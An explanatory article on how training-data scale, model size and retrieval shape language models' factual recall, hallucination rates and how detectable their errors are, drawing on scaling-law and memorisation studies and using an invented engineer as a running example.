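# How training-data scale shapes the apparent reliability of language model outputs

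## What scale means, and how a wrong answer can look reliable

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from enormous collections of text and write replies to questions or instructions. Models with more parameters, training text and computation generally answer more factual questions correctly. Even the best models still make false statements, usually in the same fluent prose as true ones. Apparent reliability is how trustworthy an answer looks to the person or program judging it. It can rise faster than the share of correct answers if the remaining errors are rarer, closer to the truth or worded more like correct answers.

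### How a model comes to write true and false sentences alike

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. For example, a model may receive the name DEEPSEEK as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time.

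The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, a developer runs the model over a huge body of text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Prediction error is measured by the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The model keeps no copy of the documents, so whatever it retains of them is stored in the parameters.

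Pretraining produces a model that continues text. In post-training, developers train it to answer questions, using example dialogues and ratings of its answers, often given by people. Kalai and colleagues argue that this stage removes some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but leaves others.

Next-token prediction does not label sentences as true or false. Biographies routinely give a date of birth, so a model gets a lot of practice with the form of such sentences. But one particular person's birthday may appear once in the training text, or never, and it can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. When a user asks for it, a date is still a very probable continuation. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday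 is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title, a university and a year. All the titles and years were wrong, though ChatGPT's year was off by only one.

A reader who does not already know the answer can do little to identify the wrong replies, because they have the same form as a right one. Kalai and colleagues argue mathematically that pretraining would lead to such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Real training text also contains falsehoods, and models repeat some of them.

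### Training text, parameters and computation

"Scale" can mean the amount of training text (in tokens), the number of parameters, or the amount of computation used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. The computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger model and more text.

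In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase into size. With ten times the computation, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times the text. Many developers followed, and the largest models of the next two years mostly learned from about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different rule after training more than 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, which in practice means about 20 tokens per parameter. One of their three methods was to fit a formula to the final loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens:

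L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*E* is the loss that remains even for an ideal model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by too little training text. For a fixed computation budget *C*, the model size that minimises *L* grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best amount of text grows as C^(α/(α+β)). The fitted values were about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, which makes the two exponents about 0.45 and 0.55. These exponents are close enough that the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes only slowly as budgets grow. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the figure of 20 as a calibration against real training runs; it does not follow exactly from the fitted coefficients. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that other groups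 have since confirmed the roughly equal growth, with the qualification that a lower ratio is best for higher-quality text.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule on one large model. An existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Both models answered trivia questions by parametric recall, meaning from their weights alone, without consulting a document. On the Natural Questions test, with 64 worked examples in the prompt, Chinchilla got 35.5% right and Gopher 28.2%. On TriviaQA, with five examples, Chinchilla got 73.2% and Gopher 63.6%. Chinchilla recalled more facts with a quarter of the parameters, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much a model knows. However, this was only one pair of models, and they also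 differed in smaller ways, such as the method used to adjust the weights during training.

Developers today deliberately depart from the 20-to-1 rule. As van Duijn and colleagues stress, the rule gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A small model is cheaper to run, so a developer who expects many users can save money by training a small model for much longer. LLaMA-3 8B, released by Meta in 2024, was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, checked 257 pretrained models whose developers had reported both parameter and token counts. The median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for models between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for models between 10 and 100 billion.

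These ratios need careful reading. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) puts Llama 2-7B at about 290 times the recommended ratio, but 2 trillion tokens over 7 billion parameters is 286 tokens per parameter, or about 14 times the recommended ratio. Many recent models also have two parameter counts, because in a mixture-of-experts model each token passes through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3 has about 670 billion parameters in total and uses 37 billion of them for each token. That makes 22 training tokens per parameter by the total count and 400 by the per-token count, according to Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download).

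"More training data" can also mean either more passes over the same text or new text. High-quality text has become scarce, and Huang and colleagues describe training on the best sources several times as common practice, with each repeat helping less than the last. A second pass gives a model another chance to retain the same facts, while new pages add facts to retain. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024) found that adding new facts raised the error rate when model size and the number of passes were held constant.

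### Why most comparisons change several things at once

The cleanest way to study scale is to train many models that differ in only one quantity. Researchers do this with small models, but large ones cost so much that developers typically train each of them once, and Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at full size. Most evidence about large models therefore comes from comparing different sizes within a family, or successive generations. The table shows what changes in some typical pairs, with figures from Hoffmann and colleagues and Epoch AI.

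| Comparison | Parameters | Training tokens | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher and Chinchilla | 280 billion and 70 billion | 0.3 trillion and 1.4 trillion | the same |
| Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-70B | 7 billion and 70 billion | 2 trillion for both | about ten times more for the larger |
| Llama 2-70B and Llama 3-70B | 70 billion for both | 2 trillion and 15 trillion | about ten times more for the newer |

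If Llama 2-70B makes fewer mistakes than Llama 2-7B, the amount of training text cannot be the reason, since both learned from 2 trillion tokens. The larger model also used more computation in training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of computation. Comparing Llama 2-70B with Llama 3-70B does not isolate the amount of text either, because the models were released nine months apart and the added 13 trillion tokens differ in content as well as number. The chat versions of the two generations probably differ in post-training too. Showing that more data made a model more reliable, or made its errors harder to spot, requires a comparison that changes the data and keeps everything else the same, and few comparisons of large models do this.

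Outsiders usually do not know which facts a model's training text contained, and Hron and colleagues give this as a reason for building their own training set. Without that knowledge, a wrong answer may mean that the fact was missing from the text, that it was there but the model did not retain it, or that the model learned a falsehood from the text. More parameters might help the model retain a fact that was in the text, but would do nothing for one that was missing.

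### Words for errors, and for noticing them

Here, as in Kalai and colleagues' work, "hallucination" means a plausible falsehood. Other definitions are narrower. Hron and colleagues, for example, count only cases in which a correct answer appeared word for word in the training data. Because definitions differ, hallucination rates from two studies are often not comparable.

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. It lets a model give fewer wrong answers without giving more right ones. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Such a program would be of little use to most people. The usual way of grading models encourages guessing instead of abstention. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing,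 even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Discrimination is how well her forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could announce a 30% chance every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Another forecaster might say 95% before every wet day and 90% before every dry one. Her numbers are far too high for the dry days, but anyone who learned the pattern could tell the days apart perfectly. Similarly, if a language model attaches a confidence to each answer,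 those confidences can be right on average and still fail to show which answers to check.

Detectability is how well a reader or an automatic detector can tell a model's wrong answers from its right ones. The confidence a model expresses is only one possible clue. Readers also use its wording, what they already know, and any sources they check. Scoring a detector by the share of its verdicts that are correct is misleading when errors are rare. As Hron and colleagues note, if a model is wrong 5% of the time, a detector that approves every answer is 95% accurate but catches no errors. That detector would also seem to improve as the model made fewer errors.

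### The undetected error rate

People who rely on a model are harmed mostly by the errors that nobody catches. The undetected error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong and go unnoticed. It equals the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that readers miss.

The numbers below are invented to show how the two factors interact. Three models each answer the same 100 questions, and readers look for mistakes. For simplicity, readers never reject a right answer.

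| Invented model | Wrong answers | Noticed | Unnoticed | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| B | 6 | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| C | 20 | 4 | 16 | 80% |

Suppose that model B replaces model A. Errors have become much harder to notice, since readers now miss five in six of them where they used to miss half. Yet only 5 wrong answers get through instead of 15, and the user is better off. If model C replaces model A instead, the errors again become harder to notice and again there are fewer of them, but 16 now get through, one more than before. By this count the user is worse off, despite a model with a better accuracy score. (C also gives ten more right answers than A, so a user for whom an unnoticed error costs little might still prefer it.)

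Readers are left with fewer unnoticed errors whenever the error rate falls by a larger factor than the share of errors they miss rises. From A to C the error rate fell by a third, so readers would have gained if they had missed less than 75% of the remaining errors, but they missed 80%. Readers of model A already miss half of its errors, so that share can at most double. Any model with fewer than 15 wrong answers therefore leaves fewer unnoticed errors than A, even if readers miss every error.

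A finding that a larger model's errors are harder to detect is therefore compatible with either outcome for the user. Determining which one holds requires both the error rate and the share of errors missed, measured for the same models on the same questions.

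## Looking a fact up compared with recalling it from learned weights

Suppose someone asks which city the bridge engineer Edda Quenby was born in. Quenby is invented, and in this example only two web pages give her birthplace, Hull. A search engine finds stored documents that match the question, which is called retrieval. A language model computes its reply from its weights, and the reply may look the same whether or not the model has retained anything about Quenby.

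### Searching for the answer

A search system indexes its documents before anyone asks a question. An inverted index lists the documents that contain each word, much as the index at the back of a book lists pages. For the question about Quenby, the software fetches the lists for "Quenby", "bridge", "engineer" and "born" and compares them, without having to read the billions of documents that contain none of these words.

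Many pages contain some of the question's words, so the system has to rank them. A common formula, BM25, scores a document by adding up points for each word of the question. Rare words add more points, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. In a store of a billion documents, with "Quenby" in ten of them and "born" in 100 million, the base-10 logarithms are 8 and 1, so the surname weighs eight times as much. Each repeat of a word adds less than the one before, and long documents are marked down because they contain many words by chance.

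Word matching does badly when a page words a fact differently from the question, for example by calling Quenby "a native of Hull". Embedding search is meant to handle such cases. A small neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It is trained to give a question and the passages that answer it similar embeddings. The system embeds the question and returns the passages with the most similar embeddings. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) compared BM25 with an embedding system called Contriever. Contriever gave better results overall, but BM25 did better for the least popular subjects, probably because word matching is good at finding unusual names.

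Many systems then rerank the best candidates with a slower network that processes the question and each candidate document together and scores how well they match. Web search engines also use other signals, such as how many pages link to a document.

A search returns a list of documents with their addresses. The user can open one, read the sentence about Hull and judge whether the publisher is trustworthy. The page may still be wrong, but the user knows where the claim came from. If no page mentions Quenby, the user can tell that the search failed. A strict word search returns an empty list. Embedding search always returns the nearest passages, however far away they are, but a user who reads them will see that they are about other people.

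### Recalling the answer from weights

A model without search turns each token of the question into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers that multiply them by tables of weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites several studies in which some of these layers worked as a memory. They took in a vector representing a subject and produced a vector containing something the model had learned about that subject.

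A simplified memory with a single table *W* shows how many facts can share the same weights. Suppose it has to link *N* keys (such as "Quenby, birthplace") to *N* values (such as "Hull"), and call the vectors for the *i*th pair k_i and v_i. One way to fill the table is to add up a small table for every pair:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ

If all the keys have length 1, multiplying *W* by the *j*th key gives

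W k_j = v_j + Σ_{i≠j} (k_i · k_j) v_i

The first term on the right is the value that belongs to the key. The sum adds a little of every other stored value, weighted by how much its key overlaps with this one. No single number in the table holds the Quenby fact, because the pairs are all spread across nearly the whole table. This is only an analogy, since a real model learns its weights by training and has many layers. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) describes experiments in which the number of pairs that small memories of this kind could hold grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters.

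Some keys must overlap because a space has only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions, and a model has to represent far more things than that. A "feature" is a property or concept that a network represents as a direction, and "superposition" is the packing of more features into a space than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in very small networks.

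For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, so that any two have an inner product of −½. If one feature is present with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. The toy networks set negative readings to zero, so the result is exactly right. If two features are present with strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1. The packing works well as long as features seldom occur together. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats this interference as distortion traded for more capacity, much as compressing a photograph loses detail to save space.

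The overlaps also follow a pattern. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a model that has to fit "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails" into three dimensions. The three hand signs share some of the space and the two sides of the coin share the rest, so "rock" interferes with "paper" but not with "heads". Related concepts can share directions because the model has to represent the relations between them. If facts about people behave the same way, Quenby's birthplace would interfere mostly with the birthplaces of other British engineers. A failed recall would then tend to produce another British city, which is the kind of error a reader is least likely to question.

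That last step is an inference from toy examples, since a feature is not a whole fact. There is some evidence from a production model. Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3.0 Sonnet and found some for particular cities and people, such as San Francisco and the chemist Rosalind Franklin. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, connect superposition to recall by treating a stored fact as a signal against a background of interference. Two random directions in a space of *n* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, so interference falls as dimensions are added. More mentions in the training text strengthen the signal. The researchers turn this into a formula linking recall to model size and topic frequency, and they stress that their data fit the account without proving it.

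### Why an answer comes out anyway

In its last step, the model gives every token *t* in its vocabulary a score z_t, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

When a language model predicts the next token, it gives every possible token a probability above zero, and the probabilities add up to 1, so this step has no equivalent of an empty list of search results. Suppose the text so far is "Edda Quenby was born in". If the weights encode her birthplace clearly, "Hull" may get 90%. If they don't, the probability spreads over London, Leeds, Glasgow and other places that often complete such sentences. The software picks one of them, and the user sees "Edda Quenby was born in Leeds". The sentence doesn't show how spread out the probabilities were, which might have warned the user.

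A model can also write "I don't know", and post-training can make it more likely to do so. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones and affects whether the model answers or says it doesn't know. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, the model declines by default and answers only when something suppresses that default. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the model can hallucinate when the mechanism misfires. This might happen with Quenby if the model had seen her name often enough in training to treat it as familiar but had not retained her birthplace.

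A user learns less from a model's "I don't know" than from an empty list of search results. The empty list shows that no indexed document contained the search terms. "I don't know" is a learned response, so a model may give it when the fact is in its weights, or fail to give it when the fact is not.

### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on short biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly which facts the models could learn. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. To measure storage, the researchers estimated how much information a model must hold to recall these attributes as accurately as it did.

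A random choice among *n* options takes log₂ *n* bits to record, so a birth city chosen from 200 took 7.6 bits. A birth date took about 16 bits, a university 8.2, a field of study 6.6 and an employer 8.0. The employer determined the city of work, so the city added no bits. With a few more bits for the name and pronoun, each person took about 50 bits. The largest set of biographies covered 20 million people, or roughly a billion bits. After enough training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter, so a set that large would fill about 500 million parameters.

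At two bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits of facts, or 2 gigabytes. LLaMA-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 11 trillion words. An English word with its space takes five or six bytes, so the text comes to around 60 terabytes, about 30,000 times the size of the facts the model could hold.

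That ratio overstates how much the model misses, because text is repetitive and contains much besides facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks, about 20 billion words together, contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, and that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold all of it. But the figure of 2 bits per parameter assumes very favourable training. Each fact has to appear about 1,000 times, usually in varied wording, and almost nothing else may compete for the model's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li relaxed these conditions one at a time, and the right-hand column of the table applies their results to 8 billion parameters.

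| Conditions | Bits per parameter | Facts in 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 | 2 GB |
| The same, with the weights then rounded to 4 bits each | 0.7 | 0.7 GB |
| 100 exposures to each fact | 1 | 1 GB |
| 100 exposures, with seven tokens of junk for each useful one | about 0.05 | about 0.05 GB |

Junk text reduced capacity by a factor of 20, but only by a factor of 2 when every useful passage began with a special marker, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page. With 1,000 exposures, the reduction was only a factor of 1.3, even without a marker. Other measurement methods give higher capacities, and Li cites an estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, which would work out to 3.6 GB. So 2 GB is the right order of magnitude for a well-trained store of frequently repeated facts. It doesn't show how well a model retains a fact from two web pages. A later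 section covers facts that appear only once.

### Popular facts and rare ones

Two studies from 2022 measured which facts models recall. The models they tested are now old and small, but the study designs are still useful. Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by putting 16 kinds of facts from the database Wikidata into question templates, such as "In what city was [name] born?" They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Ten models answered the questions without documents, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if any part of it matched an accepted answer.

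Larger models did better overall. GPT-3 got about 35% right, and GPT-Neo with 20 billion parameters got 25%. Most of the gain from size came from popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular ones, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16% and the best GPT-3 version scored 19%. Some of these correct answers were probably guesses, since a person's name often suggests a nationality and "red" is a reasonable try when the question asks for a colour.

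Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted documents in the training data, whereas Mallen and colleagues used page views. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. In a manual check of 300 documents counted this way, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The counts are rough, but they predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten matching documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

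Questions about rare facts do not seem to be inherently harder, since Kandpal and colleagues found that people who had the relevant text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and hardly changed on those that had few, where it was already poor. This is good evidence that the documents caused the difference in accuracy, although the second model also had about 30% less text and training.

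The studies disagree about how much model size helps with rare facts. Mallen and colleagues saw almost no gain, while Kandpal and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. Part of the disagreement may come from the questions, because the standard trivia sets that Kandpal and colleagues used are mostly about well-known subjects. Even if their trend continued, BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as it has, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also expected little from more text of the same kind, because separately collected datasets covered and neglected much the same facts, and five times as much text usually brought only small gains.

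Li updated the comparison by testing 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. Parameter count accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. After controlling for size, newer models did not score measurably better than older ones, whereas on reasoning tests small new models catch up with large old ones. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations. The link with size probably looks tidier than it is because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

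Together the three studies suggest that larger models recall more of the long tail, the many facts that each appear rarely in the training text. Facts about Quenby, who has two pages, are still much too rare for them to recall.

### Enlarging the document store instead of the model

A developer can also let the model look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a document store with the user's question and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. Mallen and colleagues found that adding one Wikipedia paragraph to PopQA questions raised GPT-3's accuracy by 7 percentage points overall, with the largest gain on unpopular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 2.7 billion parameters that was given a paragraph beat GPT-3 without one. Kandpal and colleagues likewise found that three retrieved paragraphs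 helped most on questions with few relevant training documents.

Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, tested the effect of enlarging the datastore while keeping the model the same. They assembled 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, code and other text, and split them into 256-word chunks. For each question, the model received the three best chunks. The researchers removed near-copies of the test questions from the search results because these might have contained the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 2-7B.

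| Test | No documents | Wikipedia only | Full store |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |

This model did better on both factual tests with a store of under 100 billion tokens than Llama 2-13B or Llama 3-8B did without one. Gains were smaller on MedQA and MMLU, which depend more on reasoning and on specialised texts that the store lacked. The full store was no better than Wikipedia alone on Natural Questions, because the reference answers for that test came from Wikipedia.

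Shao and colleagues suggest that keeping facts in a store also takes less computation than fitting them into a model's weights. To prepare the store, a network with 177 million parameters reads each chunk of text once, whereas training runs a much larger model over the same text and then adjusts its weights. Some of the computation saved is used later, since every question requires a search and a longer input. Because the facts stay in documents, a developer can correct or delete one without retraining the model.

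Even with a larger store of documents, the system still has to find the right passage. Shao and colleagues retrieved 500 chunks per question and compared a normal reranker with an ideal one that was given the correct answer. The ideal reranker did clearly better, so useful chunks were often among the 500 but not among the three passed to the model.

### What goes wrong when a model reads retrieved documents

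Retrieval removes some errors and introduces others. For Quenby, the search may return a page about a different person with the same surname, or a page that has her birthplace wrong. The model may misread the correct page and give the city where she studied instead. It may also ignore the page and answer from its weights, but still cite the page as its source. Mallen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models ignored the documents they were given.

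PopQA gives an idea of how common some of these failures are. The table divides the questions by whether GPT-3 answered correctly with and without the retrieved paragraph.

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without it | 17% | 49% |

Adding the retrieved paragraph changed 17% of GPT-3's answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. Mallen and colleagues also found that the paragraph contained an accepted answer for 42% of all questions. Their figures imply that GPT-3 was right about 84% of the time when the paragraph contained the answer. When it didn't, GPT-3 was right about 10% of the time, compared with about 22% on the same questions with no paragraph. GPT-3 got 59% of all questions wrong with a paragraph, mostly because the search had failed. In about 52% of all questions, GPT-3 was wrong and the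 paragraph lacked the answer, while in about 7% it was wrong even though the paragraph contained it.

Retrieval hurt accuracy most on popular subjects, which GPT-3 could already answer questions about from its weights. Mallen and colleagues therefore tried retrieving text only for subjects below a popularity threshold, set separately for each kind of question. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above any method that treated all questions alike.

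Those figures come from a 2022 model that received one paragraph and gave short answers. Today's assistants run several searches and write longer replies with links. In 2025 the BBC tested leading chatbots on questions about the news. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much*, reports that more than half of the answers contained significant errors and about a fifth introduced factual mistakes, such as wrong dates, numbers or names. About one in eight of the quotations that chatbots attributed to BBC articles had been altered or did not exist. These figures describe whole answers, so they do not distinguish poor searches from misreadings, and newer models have since replaced the ones the BBC tested. The altered quotations are still clear examples of citations that do not support the claim, because anyone can compare them with the article.

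Such errors can look more reliable than the same errors without a source, because a named article makes the claim seem checkable. A reader who does check can also catch them more easily than errors a model makes when answering from its weights, which come with no link to open. For example, if an assistant gives Quenby's birthplace as Leeds but links to a page that lists it as Hull, the reader can find the mistake by opening the page.

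### Tracing an answer back to the training text

Since a model's answers come in some way from its training text, one might hope to trace an answer back to its source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does part of this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data are public. The training data for the largest of these models contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

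OLMoTrace searches the training text for exact copies of phrases from an answer. Its index is a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. Phrases with the same beginning are next to each other in the list, so OLMoTrace can find the longest match for any part of an answer in about 40 steps instead of scanning trillions of tokens. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, fetches up to ten documents for each and ranks them with BM25. The index files are stored on 40 terabytes of disk, and a trace takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of around 450 tokens. Unlike retrieval-augmented generation, OLMoTrace runs after the model has written its answer and has no effect on it.

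In one example from Liu and colleagues, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool found the same words in training documents, and a user could look up the original web page to judge its quality. However, an automatic rater, whose scores mostly agreed with a human expert's, judged only 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant to the conversation.

The researchers warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. If a model wrote falsely that Edda Quenby was born in Leeds, the tool might still highlight "was born in Leeds" and show ten training pages about other people. Finding no match for a full sentence would also prove little, because the model could have learned the information from a page that worded it differently. Some methods estimate how much each training document influenced an answer, but Liu and colleagues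 think they require too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

Small edits can defeat exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports tests of tracing code to its source after its variables were renamed. OLMoTrace, which relies on exact matches, did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it did far worse than a method designed for the task. Each new name broke the match, and the remaining short pieces occurred in so many documents that the true source no longer ranked first.

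## An experiment with a known set of facts: error rates and detectability as models grow

In an early controlled study, Hron and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained language models from scratch only on facts from a database, so they could check whether a model had seen a fact it got wrong. They also trained detectors to catch the models' errors, and concluded that larger models make fewer errors but that the remaining ones are harder to detect. The evidence for fewer errors is strong, but the evidence about detection is weaker because the measure they used falls whenever errors become rarer.

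### A training set made only of facts

The facts came from Google's Knowledge Graph, which stores each as a triplet of subject, predicate and object. For the invented engineer of the previous section, a triplet might be "Edda Quenby, place of birth, Hull". The researchers put a marker before each of the three parts, joined them into a short string and trained models to predict the next token, as in ordinary pretraining. To test a model, they gave it a subject and predicate and let it complete the object. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects listed in the data for that subject and predicate.

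Each fact appeared once per pass, always in the same words, and no other triplet contradicted it. A wrong answer about a training fact therefore meant the model had failed to retain or reproduce it. The researchers also held back 19,311 triplets from every model's training data. They kept all the facts about a subject together when dividing the data, because a model that had seen someone's date of birth could otherwise work out a held-back age.

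The experiment used models of five sizes, with 3.15 million, 25.2 million, 113 million, about 400 million and 1.61 billion parameters (not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors). The number of facts and the number of passes over them also varied.

| Dataset | Triplets | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 6.5 million | 1, 2, 10, 20, 100 or 200 |
| 10% | about 65 million | 1, 2, 10 or 20 |
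| 100% | about 558 million | 1 or 2 |

This design separates model size, the number of distinct facts and repetition, which comparisons between commercial models usually mix together.

### Errors on seen and unseen facts

On a fixed dataset, larger and longer-trained models generally made fewer errors. But even the largest and longest-trained model on the 1% dataset got about 5% of the facts in its training data wrong. Models needed at least 20 passes through the data to get near the lowest error rate for their size, whereas developers usually train ordinary language models for one pass or a few. Hron and colleagues estimate that reaching a 5% error rate requires a model about ten times larger than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends.

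Lack of storage capacity probably doesn't explain the remaining errors. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store about one bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact. At that rate, a model with 1.61 billion parameters could store almost 250 bits for each of the 6.5 million triplets, and a birth date takes only about 16.

Many of the errors came from the way the software picks tokens. Before converting the model's scores into probabilities, the software can divide them by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are, so if the model gives Hull 95% and Leeds 5%, the software writes "Leeds" one time in twenty. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, here "Hull". Hron and colleagues had measured the 5% error rate at temperature 1. At temperature zero, it fell to about 1.5%, so at least two thirds of the errors at temperature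 1 were on questions the model answered correctly at temperature zero.

When a question had several right answers, such as who wrote a scientific paper, the models named fewer of them at low temperatures. The researchers found this by drawing 16 answers to each question. They point out that making fewer claims is an easy way to hallucinate less.

No model got its error rate below 50% on the facts held back from training. A model can sometimes guess such a fact from similar ones, but it cannot work out an album's track names or a stranger's date of birth. Training for 20 or more passes helped with seen facts but eventually made the models worse on unseen ones, especially at temperature zero.

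### New facts and repeated facts

Models trained on the 10% dataset had a higher error rate on their training facts than models of the same size trained on the 1% dataset for the same number of passes, even though their training took ten times the computation. This seems to contradict the usual benefit of more text. Chinchilla, for example, was trained on more text than Gopher and recalled more facts.

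Each added triplet is another fact to remember, and it seldom helps with the facts already there. Added web pages also bring new facts, but they repeat old ones in new wording. Hron and colleagues suspect that this repetition is why more ordinary text usually helps. Kandpal and colleagues' document counts support this idea, as do two papers from 2025. *FictionalQA* reviews earlier studies of memorisation and finds wide agreement that repetition increases it and that larger models need fewer repeats. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* reports that, when the model could not copy the answer from a supplied passage, it hallucinated less on average for prompts whose phrases were common in the training text.

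A trivia benchmark has the same questions however much text a model has learned from, but Hron and colleagues tested each model on its own training facts, so more training data meant a longer test. A model can get a larger share of that test wrong and still know more facts. For example, *Capacity Matters* (2025) describes a small model that memorised 46,811 triplets (94%) after training on 50,000, and 86,776 (87%) after training on 100,000.

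This growth ends when the model is full. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that the total amount memorised then stays constant, so a larger dataset leaves less for each item. If it stored one bit per parameter, Hron and colleagues' largest model would have had about 3 bits for each triplet in the full dataset, far too little for most names or dates. In a full model, pages about other engineers would leave less space for Quenby's birthplace, while more pages about Quenby could help the model retain it.

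### Training a detector for each model

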